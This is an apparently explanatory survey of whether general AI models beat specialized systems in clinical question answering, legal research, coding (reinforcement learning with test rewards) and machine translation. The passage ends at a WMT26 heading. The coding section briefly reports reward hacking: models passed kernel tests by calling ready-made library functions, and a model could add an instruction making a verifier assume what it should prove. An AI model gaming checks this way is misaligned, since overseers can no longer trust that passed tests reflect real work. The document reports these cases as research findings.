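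Part of OpenEvidence's low rating came from clarity, where it averaged 2.84. If the overall figure is a plain average of the four criteria, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, which is closer to the general models' overall averages but still below them. The physicians also flagged harmful content and hallucinations (invented facts), and the six systems did not differ significantly on either. With only 100 questions, the study could easily have missed a difference in rare but serious errors.

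The team made much of this design in response to reviewers. In the first version, one OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers to OpenAI's own HealthBench, and another, GPT-5, scored highest. One reviewer called this "epistemic circularity" and objected that the study included no physician ratings. The team then added the clinicians' questions and replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The same reviewer replied that some circularity remained, since the graders were also among the models being tested, and that the physicians' ratings should be the main evidence.

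### OpenEvidence ahead: the specialist ratings

OpenEvidence publicly attacked the study. Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that the company also contacted a different group of researchers three days after the study was published, and that this group released a preprint less than two weeks later. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search switched on.

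The 620 questions came from doctors who used OpenEvidence in the week of June 7–14, 2026. An AI model reworded them slightly to protect privacy. Each of 149 practicing physicians saw pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, with the systems' names hidden and the formatting identical. For each pair, they chose the better answer on five criteria or called it a tie.

The main measure was the win difference,

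(wins − losses) / comparisons,

which runs from −100% for a system that always loses to 100% for one that always wins. A system with 45 wins, 20 losses and 35 ties would score 25%. The table gives the results for physicians who saw the answers without citations, which was the primary analysis.

| Criterion | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
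| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | 0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence was the only system with a clear lead on any criterion, and it led on all of them. Many of the preferences were mild, though. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that a physician called "much better", its win difference on accuracy fell from 24.7% to 9.6%, which was still significant.

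They also checked whether answer length or familiarity could explain the result. Physicians might have favored longer answers, and GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its pairings, which probably accounts for some of its poor showing. But OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Gemini's and Claude's, and it had a positive score on accuracy both when its answer was longer (35.9%) and when it was shorter (17.2%). Familiarity might also have helped, since about half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts. Its win difference on accuracy was 33.8% among those users and 22.6% among the others, so familiarity may have increased its lead but does not explain all of it.

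Other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, but only 1.2% completed the evaluation, and they may have been unusually interested in such tools. Physicians who rated the same pair also agreed only modestly. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement, their agreement ranged from 23% to 38% on four criteria and was only 9% on verifiability.

### Why the results conflict

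Newer general models can't explain the difference, because they should have improved the general side's results in the later study. Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the NYU physicians rated highest but which did worse than OpenEvidence in the second study. OpenEvidence may have improved between the two tests, but the company does not number its releases, so it is unclear whether both studies tested the same version.

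The source of the questions probably matters, because doctors may take different problems to OpenEvidence than to a hospital's GPT, and a product tuned for its users should do best on what those users ask. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's clinicians asked short questions, and Palmer reports that the OpenEvidence questions were far longer. But the 20 randomly chosen examples that Feng and colleagues print are each no longer than a sentence, so length may not be the main difference.

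Feng and colleagues also ran their evaluation on 187 HealthBench questions, which did not come from OpenEvidence's users. OpenEvidence still led on every criterion, but its win difference on accuracy fell to 14.1%, so the choice of questions may account for part of its lead. That choice can't explain why the NYU team found OpenEvidence behind on questions from the same benchmark.

Grading is a better candidate there. Language models graded the NYU team's HealthBench answers, and Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, told Palmer that such graders "tend to reward family resemblance". There is good evidence of such a bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight general models answer Feng and colleagues' 620 questions and then rank the answers, including their own, with the names hidden. On average, a model placed its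 own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. All eight models favored their own answers, even those whose answers were among the weakest.

But a model that favors its own answers does not necessarily favor general models over medical products. Feng and colleagues also used their three general models to judge the answer pairs, and these judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best. They ranked the other systems much less reliably, and GPT-5.5 especially favored its own answers. This bias may not be large enough to explain the NYU result on HealthBench, and it does not affect the NYU physicians' ratings.

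The two studies used different criteria. The NYU physicians scored clarity, where OpenEvidence was weak, while the later study scored source quality and verifiability, which a product built around citations should do well on. The later study also matched physicians to questions in their specialty and asked them to compare two answers side by side. The NYU physicians scored each answer separately and are not known to have been matched by specialty. Specialists are more likely to notice errors in their own field, so the later study's accuracy ratings probably deserve more weight, but OpenEvidence's win difference was smallest on accuracy.

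How the researchers accessed OpenEvidence may matter as much as any of this. The NYU team had no programming interface to the clinical products, so it entered every question and collected every answer by hand. Feng and colleagues had such an interface, and they used it because copying from the website can cut off text or spoil its format. Either problem would lower a product's ratings for completeness and clarity. Rerunning the NYU questions through the interface would show how much this mattered.

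Both studies also came from interested parties. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the NYU study. The company claimed that the NYU researchers had asked for access to its system to power their own competing product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after it refused. Oermann stood by the results and replied that his team had disclosed its interests as the journal required. The team had submitted the paper on December 1, 2025, months before the dispute became public, but that date alone doesn't show whether OpenEvidence had already refused access.

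In the later study, OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped design the data collection, and recruited and paid the physicians. None of the researchers worked for the company, and Feng analyzed the data under a plan fixed in advance, with the systems' names hidden. The researchers also released the questions, answers and ratings so others can check the work. UpToDate complained that outsiders could not reproduce the NYU result because the team had published only a sample of its 100 questions.

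OpenEvidence's most forceful objection was contamination. Its chief executive, Daniel Nadler, told Palmer that the study compared models that had the test answers in their training data with one whose makers had chosen to leave them out. This objection is fair for MedQA and HealthBench, which are public, but it doesn't apply to the 100 private questions, on which the general models also won. Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, outside experts whom Spichak interviewed, found the private questions the most convincing part of the study. Ghassemi added that overall ratings may favor general models because they write more fluently.

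Neither study settles which kind of system gives better medical answers. The NYU physicians rated general models above the clinical products on questions from a hospital's own chatbot, but in the later study OpenEvidence beat newer general models on questions from its own users. Feng and colleagues gave the general models little prompting beyond the question, so better prompting might have narrowed the gap. They attribute OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customization for a particular group of users, which a competitor could in principle copy with a general model.

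### Harmful errors

A third project, *First, do NOHARM* (2025), examined whether following an AI system's advice would hurt the patient. Researchers from a network led by Stanford and Harvard physicians released it as a preprint in December 2025 and updated it in July 2026. They assembled 1,100 tasks from real cases in which primary care doctors had consulted specialists. Experts then rated how much each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, would help or harm the patient. These ratings let the researchers count a missing recommendation as an error, which a test of factual accuracy would not do.

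The updated version compared 20 general models with four clinical products, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. Palmer reports severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases for the clinical products and 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models, so even the worst clinical product did better than the best general model. The differences among the four clinical products were not significant. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an urgent test.

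This agrees with Feng and colleagues' result, and it comes from a group that OpenEvidence did not recruit. Part of the clinical products' advantage may come from instructions to be thorough, since a system that lists more of the appropriate actions tends to omit fewer. General models also improved when several worked on a case as a team, which is consistent with this explanation. Developers of general models could adopt either method without medical training.

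The project also included a randomized trial with 101 US physicians. Those with AI assistance did better than those with conventional resources, but they often left out good recommendations from the AI and scored below many of the AI systems working alone. OpenEvidence (2026) reports that physicians in a group free to use any tool used its product for 22.3% of their responses, compared with 19.8% for all other outside chatbots combined. These figures come from a press release and a small sample, but they suggest that general models have not yet overtaken this product in use.

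Doctors can use both kinds of tool. Rodman, who directs AI programs at a medical education center, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups like drug doses and a general model for second opinions on difficult cases. This makes sense if retrieval helps more with finding documented answers than with reasoning about unusual patients. OpenEvidence is now trying to compete on difficult cases too. In its own tests, reported by TechTarget, Darwin beat three leading general models on the NOHARM benchmark as well as on MedQA, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

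No study has yet linked any of these scores to patients' outcomes. Oermann and Nadler, who agree on little else, both told Palmer that researchers should compare outcomes for patients whose doctors have the tools and patients whose doctors don't.

### Legal research

Legal products also combine a language model with search over a specialized library. A court decision is useful to a lawyer only if it is real, still valid and from the right jurisdiction, so the library might matter even more than in medicine.

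In October 2025, the *Vals Legal AI Report* from Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, compared ChatGPT, using web search, with three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. All four systems answered about 80% of the questions accurately, roughly ten points more than a group of lawyers. The legal products scored about six points higher than ChatGPT on average for supporting their answers with suitable authorities. Web search was apparently enough for ChatGPT to get most answers right, but not to find the best source for them. The two largest legal publishers, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, did not take part, so the comparison left out the biggest private libraries.

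In 2024, Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, published BigLaw Bench, a test based on the work of large law firms. Harvey's specialized system beat the general models of the time on this test. Less than a year later, *Expanding Harvey's Model Offerings* (2025) reported that seven general models now outperformed that original system. Harvey responded by offering models from Anthropic and Google alongside OpenAI's. It could replace the model and keep the rest of the product because its sources, workflows and interface were separate from the model.

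## Reinforcement learning in programming

In programming, general models overtook specialized ones more through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards than through prompting or retrieval. This method needs problems and a computer that can check the answers, but no private archive like NYU Langone's, so the developers of general models could use it as easily as anyone else.

### Training on test results

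Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe a recent example of this training in detail. They work for Surge AI, a company that sells training data, and they trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an openly available coding model, on 1,700 tasks built by experts. Most of the tasks ask for a change to existing software. For each of those, the training goes as follows:

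1. The model attempts the task eight times, each time in a separate copy of the software.
2. Hidden tests check whether each attempt makes the requested change and whether everything that worked before still works.
3. Each attempt gets a reward R, the share of the new checks that it passes. If it breaks anything that worked before, R is 0.
4. The training software compares each reward with the others in the group by computing A = (R − mean) / standard deviation.
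5. It adjusts the weights so that attempts with a positive A become more probable and those with a negative A less so, and it caps the size of each change.

An attempt that passes 3 of 12 new checks gets a reward of 0.25. One that passes all 12 but fails one of 100 older tests gets 0, so the model cannot earn a reward by breaking old features to add new ones. If four of the eight attempts score 1 and four score 0, A is 1 for the attempts that scored 1 and −1 for the others.

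When all eight attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. With an all-or-nothing reward, where each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of this is

q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸,

which is 43% for q = 0.1 and 66% for q = 0.05. Partial credit rescues many of these groups. But a model that cannot even partly solve a task still gets no signal from it, so the method works only after pretraining has produced a model that sometimes succeeds.

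Code suits reinforcement learning because tests are quick and automatic, and they accept any program that behaves correctly. A short program takes seconds to test, while a hospital has to wait 30 days to learn whether a patient came back. Comparing a program's text with a reference solution works much less well because two correct programs can look completely different. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that a standard measure of text similarity often scored wrong programs above correct ones.

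Tests can still miss errors, and models trained by reinforcement learning will learn to exploit whatever the tests miss. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that had to write their own low-level code for graphics chips but passed the tests by calling ready-made library functions. One remedy is a program verifier, which checks by proof that a program meets a formal specification for every possible input. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, used a verifier as the source of rewards. On one benchmark, the share of new problems for which their models produced verified code rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. They also had to guard against cheating, because a model could add an instruction that made the verifier assume what it was supposed to prove.

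### How far the skill spreads

A programmer has to break a problem into parts, check intermediate results and drop approaches that fail. These habits are useful elsewhere, which may explain why training on code can improve other skills. *SWE-RL* (2025) reports that a Llama 3 model trained by reinforcement learning only on software changes improved on five other kinds of task, including mathematics and general language understanding. A version trained to imitate solutions got worse on average.

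Mehta and colleagues compared attempts from before and after training to find the source of the improvement. On one test, the original model's median failed attempt passed 86% of the checks for the requested change. These attempts typically failed because the model forgot a requirement, tested only the cases it had already handled, or broke something that used to work. The trained model avoided these mistakes on the tasks it newly solved. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and that training taught it how to finish a job. They read attempts only from tasks where training had helped, so the sample favors this explanation.

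Skills learned through reinforcement learning do not transfer to every field. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models trained with reinforcement learning to the models they came from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87% in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.19% in other fields. One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30% in its own field and lost 23% elsewhere. In a more controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on code, and one on subjects that depend more on knowledge. Training on mathematics improved results in code, and vice versa, but neither improved results in fields such as law and medicine. Larger models may generalize better, but these results suggest that a general model needs suitable training in each group of related fields, not only in code.

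### The specialist era

The first successful coding models did not use reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues made OpenAI's Codex by training GPT models, with up to 12 billion weights, on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub. They tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems that they wrote by hand so that the answers would not already be online. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, while the general GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts at each problem, Codex wrote at least one correct program for 70.2% of them, but it could not reliably identify which one was correct.

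DeepMind built AlphaCode around that gap. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) describes models with up to 41 billion weights, pretrained entirely on code and then fine-tuned on 13,328 programming contest problems. For a new problem, AlphaCode wrote up to millions of candidate programs and ran them on the examples in the problem statement. This eliminated about 99% of them but could still leave thousands. A second model then generated more inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the programs that gave the same outputs. Correct programs agree with one another, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways, so a large group was more likely to be correct. AlphaCode submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in all.

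On Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, AlphaCode had an estimated rating of 1238 and finished on average in the top 54.3% of participants. Its developers also had to fix the tests in their dataset, because 62% of a sample of programs that passed the original tests were wrong. They cut that to 4% by adding tests and removing problems that had too few.

By 2023, good coding models were openly available. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's general Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, 85% of them code. A 7-billion-weight version with extra Python training scored 38.4% on HumanEval, while the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 scored 30.5%. The Python version of the model from *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023), which was trained only on code, scored 33.6%. Domain pretraining therefore helped far more in programming than it usually did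 in medicine.

Even so, GPT-4, a general model, scored 67.0%, ahead of every Code Llama model in the first release. A 70-billion-weight Code Llama reached 67.8% some months later. General training had also become a better starting point for specialized models. Chen and colleagues had found that starting from a pretrained language model made Codex learn faster but did not improve its final performance. Rozière and colleagues later found that starting from Llama 2 gave better results than training on code alone with the same training budget.

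### o1, o1-ioi and o3

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares a specialized system with two general ones. The first system, o1, was a general reasoning model. The second, o1-ioi, was a version of o1 prepared for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, with further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems and a hand-designed selection strategy. The third, o3, was a later general model with much more reinforcement learning and no such strategy.

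The strategy of o1-ioi resembled AlphaCode's. IOI problems have subtasks that are scored separately, so the software treated each subtask as its own problem and generated 10,000 programs for it. It grouped the programs by their outputs on inputs the model had written, and ranked the groups by a learned score, with penalties for failed tests. Then it submitted up to 50 programs for each problem, starting with the hardest subtask. The engineers tuned the penalties by simulating earlier years' contests.

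The table gives the results on recent Codeforces contests. The percentile is the share of human competitors with a lower rating.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a general model without reasoning training | 808 | 11 |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62 |
| o1 | 1673 | 89 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96 |
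| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 98 |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8 |

The ratings work much like those in chess. The probability that competitor A finishes ahead of competitor B is about

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. By this formula, o3 would finish ahead of the full o1-ioi system in about 95% of contests. The hand-built strategy had been valuable, since it supplied 407 of the 541 points by which o1-ioi beat o1, but the step from o1-ioi to o3 was worth another 510. The table also suggests how much reasoning training mattered. GPT-4o was well below AlphaCode's 1238 two years after AlphaCode appeared, while o1-preview was slightly above it, although AlphaCode competed in different contests.

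At the IOI, o1-ioi competed under the same rules as the students, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions for each. It scored 213 points out of 600, close to the middle of the field. Submitting 50 of its programs per problem at random would have scored 156. When OpenAI later allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 without any selection strategy, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360. Like Codex, o1-ioi had written enough correct programs, in this case for a gold medal, but could not pick out enough of them within the submission limit.

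OpenAI tested o3 on the same problems after the contest, under the 50-submission limit, and it scored 396. The model wrote about 1,000 programs for each whole problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken o3 the most computation. During training, o3 had learned part of what the engineers had built by hand. On some problems it first wrote a slow but simple program, then compared that program's outputs with those of its fast solution.

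### The generality of o3

o3 was a general model, but OpenAI had trained its reasoning models on code and monitored o3's progress during training with a separate set of Codeforces problems. It had also used far more computing power to train o3 than o1. The result therefore shows that a developer can give a general model enough training in one field to beat a specialized system while keeping its broader abilities. It does not show that a general model can beat a specialist without such training or with equal computing power.

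To obtain o3's Codeforces rating, OpenAI generated 1,162 programs for each problem, ranked them with a learned scoring function and allowed up to ten submissions. On one problem, only six of the programs were correct, so ten random choices would have had about a 5% chance of including a correct one, but the scoring function ranked a correct program first. A user who asks for a single program should therefore expect weaker results than the rating suggests.

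OpenAI did not report how o3 would have done with o1-ioi's strategy. The evidence therefore shows that o3 could win without hand-built selection, though such selection might still have raised its score. Such strategies remain useful for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b, an open model, by grouping and ranking its programs and submitting them in turn.

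Without a special selection strategy, o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. This is the best evidence that o3's skill extended beyond contests, although OpenAI later audited the test and found flaws in it.

### Coding models since o3

General models soon did better. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025) reports that 139 university teams had five hours to solve twelve problems at the International Collegiate Programming Contest finals on September 4, 2025. OpenAI's system solved all twelve, and the best human team solved eleven. Mostafa Rohaninejad of OpenAI said that the company had used several general reasoning models, including GPT-5, with no training for this contest and "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The system's first submission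 was correct on eleven problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten problems, including one that no human team solved.

Companies still make separate coding models, but their general models sometimes absorb the same abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex for programming in early 2026, and it was briefly the company's best model for code. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding reasoning and computer use* notes that there was no general reasoning model with the same number. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes the next general model as incorporating the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. According to heise online's *GPT-5.4*, the new model also replaced a related coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark,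 as OpenAI's recommendation for developers.

Other companies sell coding models on speed and price. Cursor makes a program in which developers write code with AI assistance. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, explains that Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and continued its pretraining on mostly code. It then applied reinforcement learning in a close imitation of its own product, so the model practiced with the tools it would later use. Cursor followed the same recipe for Composer 2.5, which it released in May 2026. handyai, in *Model Drop*, lists these scores against two of the leading general models of that month:

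| Test | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |
| CursorBench 3.1, default settings | 63.2% | 61.6% | 59.2% |

Composer 2.5 roughly matched Opus 4.7 on all three tests but scored 13 points below GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of difficult command-line tasks. It led only on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, and Opus 4.7 scored higher there, with 64.8%, when run at its highest effort setting.

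Composer 2.5 also did well in independent tests. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third on its index of coding agents, second on both time and cost per task, and first on a set of hard software problems. The standard version costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, and a faster version costs six times as much. On this evidence, a specialized model could come close to the best general models at a low price, although general models have improved since May.

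Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder is an openly available example. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that the Qwen team trained the model by running code in 20,000 environments at once and claimed leading results on SWE-bench Verified. That claim is self-reported and now a year old, so it is weak evidence of how the model compares with current general models.

Newer tests leave more room for improvement. Before Mehta and colleagues trained it further, Kimi K2.7 Code scored 67.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but solved none of the 66 tasks in the much harder Terminal-Bench 4. After one pass through the 1,700 training tasks, it scored 82.0% on the first test and 7.6% on the second. On a set of 20 projects that can take an expert hundreds of hours, its successes rose from one to five. Surge AI has a commercial interest in these results, and it ran the trained model only once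 on each test. But if so few tasks can improve a coding model this much, developers of general models can buy or build similar tasks, and specialists will find it hard to keep a lead gained from this kind of training.

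## Transfer between languages in translation

A sentence can have many correct translations, and no automatic check can certify that a given one is correct, so translation has no equivalent of a program's tests. General models caught up with specialized translation systems mainly through transfer, which means using what they learned from text in one language to work in another.

### Two designs

The older design is the *encoder-decoder*. One half of the network, the encoder, reads a whole sentence in the source language, and the other half, the decoder, writes the translation one token at a time. Training uses the same loss as language-model pretraining, except that each prediction also depends on the source sentence. The designs differ more in their training data. An encoder-decoder needs millions of sentences that people have already translated, whereas a language model trains mostly on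 text in one language at a time. Its training data also includes some translations, such as bilingual web pages, but not every sentence needs a translation.

Zong, Bei and colleagues (2025), in *DLUT and GTCOM's Large Language Model Based Translation System for WMT25*, built both kinds. They trained their encoder-decoders on 10.6 million to 120 million sentence pairs per language pair. They also used *back-translation*, the usual way to make use of untranslated text. To improve a Czech-to-Ukrainian system, a second model translates Ukrainian text into Czech, and the system trains on the resulting pairs.

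Language models can also use more context. The English word "it" may need a masculine, feminine or neuter pronoun in Czech, depending on a noun two sentences earlier, and a system that translates one sentence at a time lacks that information. A language model can read the whole document, along with instructions about tone, terminology or formatting. Smaller models often fail at this. When the organizers of a 2025 translation contest asked language models to translate whole documents and keep the paragraph breaks, GPT-4.1 did so for 97% of the material and Llama 3.1 8B for 27%.

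### How knowledge crosses languages

Transfer between languages happens in both designs. NLLB ("No Language Left Behind"), an encoder-decoder model that Meta released in 2022, covers about 200 languages and uses the same weights for many of them. Hindi and Bhojpuri share a script and many words, so training on Hindi also adjusts weights that the model uses for Bhojpuri.

Training on one language can improve translation of another even if the two share no words. A network with limited capacity does better if it represents each idea once instead of separately for every language, so sentences with the same meaning tend to produce similar internal vectors. To translate into a language, the model mainly needs to learn to turn those vectors into sentences in that language, and it can learn much of this from untranslated text. A general language model is trained on far more untranslated text than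 a translation system has sentence pairs, and it also learns facts that help it resolve ambiguities.

### What automatic scores reward

Whether this made general models better translators depends partly on how researchers measure quality. The traditional measure, BLEU, counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a human reference. If the reference is "The committee postponed the vote," the accurate translation "The panel delayed the ballot" shares only two of five words and no two-word phrase, while the incorrect "The committee canceled the vote" shares four words. BLEU tends to favor the older encoder-decoders because they learn human translators' usual wording from sentence pairs, while language models paraphrase more freely.

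Learned metrics such as COMET and MetricX are neural networks that predict human ratings, and they can give a good paraphrase a high score. Zong and colleagues compared their encoder-decoders with Gemma 3 27B, a general model from Google, on both BLEU and xCOMET, a later version of COMET. The table compares zero-shot Gemma with the better version of each encoder-decoder, with or without back-translation.

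| Languages | Sentence pairs (millions) | BLEU, encoder-decoder | BLEU, Gemma | xCOMET, encoder-decoder | xCOMET, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to German | 120.4 | 29.7 | 25.5 | 93.7 | 94.2 |
| English to Serbian | 114.0 | 38.4 | 26.6 | 90.5 | 90.3 |
| English to Russian | 77.5 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| English to Ukrainian | 24.6 | 26.2 | 27.2 | 67.6 | 80.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 10.6 | 28.3 | 30.5 | 88.7 | 91.5 |

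In Zong and colleagues' comparison, Gemma and the encoder-decoder scored within about half a point of each other on xCOMET where the encoder-decoder had more than 75 million sentence pairs. Gemma led clearly only on the two Ukrainian pairs, which had the least paired data, and it also led there on BLEU. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that language models are much better at preserving meaning. Transfer would predict a larger lead where paired data is scarce, although five language pairs can't establish a trend and no person judged the output.

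Fine-tuning Gemma on 100,000 sentence pairs raised its BLEU score for Serbian by more than five points but its xCOMET score by less than one. The extra training apparently taught the model to match the wording of the reference translations more than their meaning.

Learned metrics have a different bias, which comes from systems that use them to choose their own output. Such a system writes many translations of a passage and submits the one that a metric rates highest. In *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, it instead picks the translation that is on average most similar to the others, usually with a learned metric as the measure of similarity. Write the metric's score as

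m(y) = q(y) + e(y),

where q is the true quality of translation y and e is the metric's error. Picking the highest m favors a high q, but it also favors a high e. If eight candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the chosen one scores on average about 2.8 points above its true quality. A rival that submits its only translation gets no such bonus. Similar metrics make similar errors, so much of the bonus survives when the judges use a related metric. Training a model with a metric as the reward has the same effect.

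### WMT from 2023 to 2025

Human judgments are the best protection against these biases. The largest regular set of such judgments comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where researchers and companies translate unseen texts. Its organizers subtitled their 2023 report "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet" and their 2024 report "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet."

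*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems and 30 language pairs. People judged the translations for about half of the pairs. For most of those, annotators marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. The organizers chose unusually difficult documents where they had enough to choose from. All but one of the outside submissions used language models.

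Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model with no special preparation, beat the other systems in 14 of the judged pairs. The table shows the best result for each of some other systems. A range of ranks, such as 1–3, means the judgments could not separate the system from those ranked near it.

| System | Type | Best rank | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algharb | Qwen 3 14B tuned for translation | 1 | English to Chinese |
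| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Tencent's 7B model tuned for translation | 1–3 | English to Korean |
| GPT-4.1 | General model | 1–3 | Czech to Ukrainian |
| Claude 4 | General model | 2–4 | Czech to German |
| ONLINE-B | Commercial translation service | 3–4 | English to Serbian |
| Tower-Plus 9B | Language model tuned for translation | 6 | English to Icelandic |
| NLLB | Encoder-decoder | 8–10 | English to Bhojpuri |

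Shy-hunyuan-MT is the clearest example of a system that lost its lead under human evaluation. It came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but people rated it considerably below the top systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned that the automatic rankings might favor systems that rerank their own output. Kocmi and colleagues add that some teams had trained their models on one of the judging methods. Shy-hunyuan-MT was still strong for its size, reaching the top group in ten language pairs among open systems with at most 20 billion parameters.

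The general models had not made human translators redundant either. In Icelandic, the professional translation scored 20 points higher than Gemini's. But human translations reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them, so the commissioned translations also varied in quality.

### Languages with little text

NLLB, a specialized system built for languages with little text on the web, ranked no higher than eighth at WMT25, even though general models rarely see such languages. Its best result was in Bhojpuri, where the top system scored 94.5 out of 100. A system that combined NLLB with a language model ranked no higher than 9th–13th in Maasai.

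The Maasai ranking is weak evidence for or against any kind of system, because the annotators' scores barely agreed (a correlation of 0.17) and the human translation didn't reach the top group. The best system averaged 11.5 out of 100, which would suggest that every system failed if the scores were reliable.

In *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent expanded its translation models from 38 to 102 languages. It tested translation to and from English for 64 languages with less available text, and between Mandarin and five other languages used in China, including Tibetan and Uyghur. Two language models graded the translations from 0 to 100.

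| System | Type | 64 languages with English | Five languages with Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General, with reasoning | 95.1 | 90.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General, with reasoning | 93.8 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | General, without reasoning | 93.0 | 81.9 |
| Hy-MT3, 30B | Tuned for translation | 92.7 | 83.9 |
| Microsoft Translator | Commercial service | 79.4 | 55.8 |
| Hy-MT2, 30B | Tuned, earlier version | 67.8 | 79.5 |
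| Tower-Plus 72B | Tuned for translation | 55.8 | 27.6 |

Hy-MT3 is the same size as Hy-MT2, so its 25-point gain on the 64 languages probably came mostly from training on them. Specializing in translation helped little without text in the right languages. With it, Hy-MT3 roughly matched a much larger general model that didn't reason first, but still scored below the two that did.

These results come from a developer's own tests and depend on which model is the judge. With a different judge, Hy-MT3 tied with Claude on the five languages paired with Mandarin and came within two points of GPT-6.1 Sol. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the two main judges, also received the highest average score of any translator in the test when its reasoning was switched on, though not from the alternative judge. Ansari and colleagues found the same kind of self-preference in medicine.

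Even smaller languages remain largely untested. The WMT26 contest (2026) included translation from English into Northern Sámi and into Ladin and Ligurian, which are spoken in Italy. *Hy-MT3* uses the contest's texts but leaves out all three languages.

Transfer can also cause a model to translate into the wrong language. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, had seven language models translate the documents for 16 of the WMT26 language pairs and combined two learned metrics to pick the best translation of each. Of the 198 translations picked for Kazakh, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian. Of the 198 picked for Belarusian, 63 were in Ukrainian or Russian. Both target languages have a neighbor with far more training text. The metrics failed to catch the error, probably because they too represent meaning largely independently of language. A penalty based on a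 language detector removed all of these cases with almost no reduction in the metrics' scores.

### WMT26

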